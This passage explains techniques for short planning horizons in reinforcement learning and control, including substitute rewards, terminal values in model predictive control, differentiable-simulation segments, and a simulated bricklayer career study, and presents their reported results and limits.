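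On five simulated-robot tasks, the method generally learned faster than the standard algorithm, SAC, although the gain was small on one task and the final result may have been worse on another. Shaping the rewards without shortening the horizon did worse than leaving them unchanged. Cheng and colleagues suggest that shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and that the agent still tries to work out the distant future. Shortening the horizon with a guess of zero didn't help, so the benefit seems to depend on both the guess and the shorter horizon.

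### Learning substitute rewards

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor leave the agent's discount factor too low for its task and train a second network to supply substitute rewards. They train this network on pairs of recorded stretches of behavior, so that the stretch with the higher true total reward also has the higher discounted total of substitute rewards.

Suitable rewards exist when γ is above zero, because dividing the reward at step t by γ^t cancels the discounting. With γ at 0.5, the quick actions in the five-decision task would earn 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, and the penalty would be 640. These rewards would presumably bring back the instability that discounting was meant to avoid, so the method is useful only if the network finds better ones. With γ at 0, rewards that rank every pair of attempts correctly may not exist, because two attempts can begin in the same way and end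 differently.

In one grid example, each step loses 1 point, or half a point if it is in a puddle. The best route to the goal earns −6.5, but an ordinary agent with a discount factor γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and earns −11. Tessler and Mannor found substitute rewards that led even a one-step agent to the goal, but they calculated those rewards from the true values.

In a harder test, the network had to learn the rewards while the one-legged Hopper robot from the time-limit experiments learned to hop for 1,000 steps. The table shows the average undiscounted return over five training runs.

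| Discount factor | Original rewards | Substitute rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The substitutes helped most at discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, where the agent was moderately short-sighted. They didn't help at 1, where the problem was unstable learning. Results at low discount factors also varied a lot between runs.

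The method needs no extra practice with the robot, but it needs much more computation. To limit the computation, Tessler and Mannor trained the reward network on stretches of at most 100 steps, so no stretch could contain both an action and a penalty 200 steps later. The network could still learn from the steps shortly before the penalty that a damaged state was bad, but it would have to generalize to earlier steps without direct evidence.

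### Moving windows in control engineering

Engineers have long controlled chemical plants and other machinery with model predictive control, which plans over a moving window. They usually minimise a cost, such as the distance from a target temperature, and want the system to be *stable*, meaning that it returns to its target after a disturbance.

Planning over a short window can make a stable system unstable. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl's textbook, *MPC book 2nd edition 4th printing*, gives an example with one internal quantity, x, and a measured error equal to the previous x minus two-thirds of the current x. The controller minimizes the square of the error plus a thousandth of the squares of x and the control input. Without control, disturbances shrink by about 18% per step.

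| Steps in the window | Effect on a disturbance at each step |
|---|---|
| 5 | grows by 31% |
| 7 | shrinks by 1% |
| No end | shrinks by 34% |

The controller can hold the measured error at zero only by multiplying x by 1.5 at every step. After five steps, the square of x is about 58 times its starting value, which adds little to the objective because its weight is a thousandth. After 20 steps, it is about 11 million times its starting value. The five-step controller re-plans constantly, but each new plan lets x grow a little more because that adds little to its five-step objective.

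Seven steps are enough here, but only just. Instead of searching for a long enough window, engineers can add a terminal cost and a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end within a chosen set of states. The textbook proves that the system is stable under some mild technical conditions if the controller can do the following from any state in that set:

- stay within the set for another step
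- reduce the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step.

The proof compares each plan with the next. After carrying out the first step of a plan, the controller can keep the rest of it and add one more step of this kind at the end. This extended plan costs less than the old plan by at least the cost of the step just taken, and the new best plan costs no more than the extended plan. The planned cost therefore keeps falling until the system reaches its target. Adding up these reductions also shows that the whole run costs no more than the first plan predicted.

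In terms of rewards, the terminal value U must never be higher than one real reward plus U for the next state. Cheng and colleagues call a guess with this property (after discounting) *improvable*, and show that such guesses lead to less bias. In the five-decision task, a U of −20 after any quick action meets this condition, but a U of −4 fails at the last step because the real reward there is −20. A designer can therefore use a rough terminal value if it is pessimistic and consistent from one step to the next, although the resulting policy may not be the best.

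A constraint alone can also be enough. If every plan in the five-decision task had to end without a quick action, the agent would stay patient, and the designer wouldn't need to know the size of the penalty. But the agent would also stay patient if the penalty were only 4 points, even though always taking the quick action would then be better. The stability proof assumes an accurate model, and disturbances or model errors can leave the controller in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraint.

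### Short segments in a simulator

Some simulators can calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each action would change later rewards, by tracing the effects back one step at a time. Over a long task, these effects can multiply until the gradient is useless. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) found in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* that the gradient's size exceeded a million in a 1,000-step task with a simulated humanoid. They instead trained on 32-step segments, adding a learned estimate of the later rewards (a terminal value) at the end of each. Every new segment began where the last one stopped, so training still covered the later parts of the task. On a humanoid moved by simulated muscles, this method took less than a seventeenth of the training time of the best standard algorithm.

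This kind of training also requires the terminal value estimate to have the right slope, meaning how it changes from one state to a nearby one. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) points out that everything after the segment affects the policy only through this slope. *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the slope can be wrong even if the estimate is accurate. For example, an estimate that is never off by more than 0.1 points can still rise where the true value falls, which would push the policy in the wrong direction.

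Some tasks may not need a terminal value. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024) divided 240 steps of walking into ten segments and described no learned value at the end of any segment. The policy learned to walk within minutes and also worked on a real four-legged robot. They measured speed, height and balance at every step of training, so most mistakes probably showed up within the same segment. They warn that short segments bias the gradient and may limit what a robot can learn.

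### When the full objective is not enough

Even with every late cost restored, a learner that makes only small changes may not find the patient policy in the five-decision task, as noted earlier. How it starts out matters. Suppose it takes the quick action with probability q at each of its last four decisions. Being patient at the first decision loses 1 point, and saves 20 only if the agent is patient at all the others too. On average, the change is

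20(1 − q)⁴ − 1

This is positive only if q is below about 0.53. If q starts above that, the learner will move towards always taking the quick action and end at −15.

*Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) studies a larger version of this problem by simulating a bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65. Each year, the agent divides its time among seven activities and chooses how hard to work at each. Laying blocks earns the most reward and does the most damage to the knees. Cartilage wears away faster once less than 60% of it is left.

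Under a policy trained with PPO on the undiscounted total, careers ended at an average age of 27.8. All 2,000 test careers ended because the bricklayer broke a rule requiring at least 15% of the time to be spent laying blocks, averaged over five years, rather than from worn-out knees. The agent's observations didn't include its recent averages, which caused part of the failure. Another policy was trained with careers that could continue after a violation, with a penalty for each year below 15%. It did even worse under the real rule, with careers ending at an average age of 24.7.

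Maass and Janzen then fixed the division of time at the best one found by dynamic programming, so the learner now chose only its effort. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last year to find the best action in each state. The learner reached age 65 in all ten training runs, but in eight of them it worked at maximum effort at age 16 and slowed down as the damage built up. These runs ended with 52% of the cartilage left, compared with 79% under the policy from dynamic programming, which kept effort low from the start.

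Training over a longer horizon did not change this pattern. The runs that followed the pattern ended with about the same amount of cartilage whether the learner trained on 13, 20, 30 or all 49 years. With training on all 49 years, all eight of these runs reached maximum starting effort within the first 1% of training. Starting the learner at low effort raised the number of runs that avoided the pattern from two in ten to four in ten.

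Another result suggests that the learning method caused more of the problem than the objective did. Maass and Janzen also used CMA-ES, a search method that tries many complete solutions and concentrates on the better ones. They used it to set the level of effort and the share of time spent laying blocks in each year, without reacting to the damage. The best schedule it found matched the dynamic programming solution in total reward, damage and remaining cartilage to three significant figures. An agent could therefore follow a good policy even if it couldn't see the damage.

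Maass and Janzen report the gap in cartilage, not in total reward, so it is unclear how much reward the eight runs lost through their early effort. They argue that, in careers that reach 65, runs that keep more cartilage also earn more total reward, but one of their own runs appears to be an exception. It started at low effort and kept 78% of its cartilage by doing almost no work late in its career, so it is very unlikely to have earned the most reward.

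The simulators also limit what the study can show. The learner in the runs with fixed time shares practised on an exact copy of the simulated career, which a real learner wouldn't have. Maass and Janzen repeated the study with a 20-season basketball career and found the same heavy early effort in only four of ten runs. Both careers were built on the same simulation program and used the same formula for how lost cartilage increases strain on the knee.
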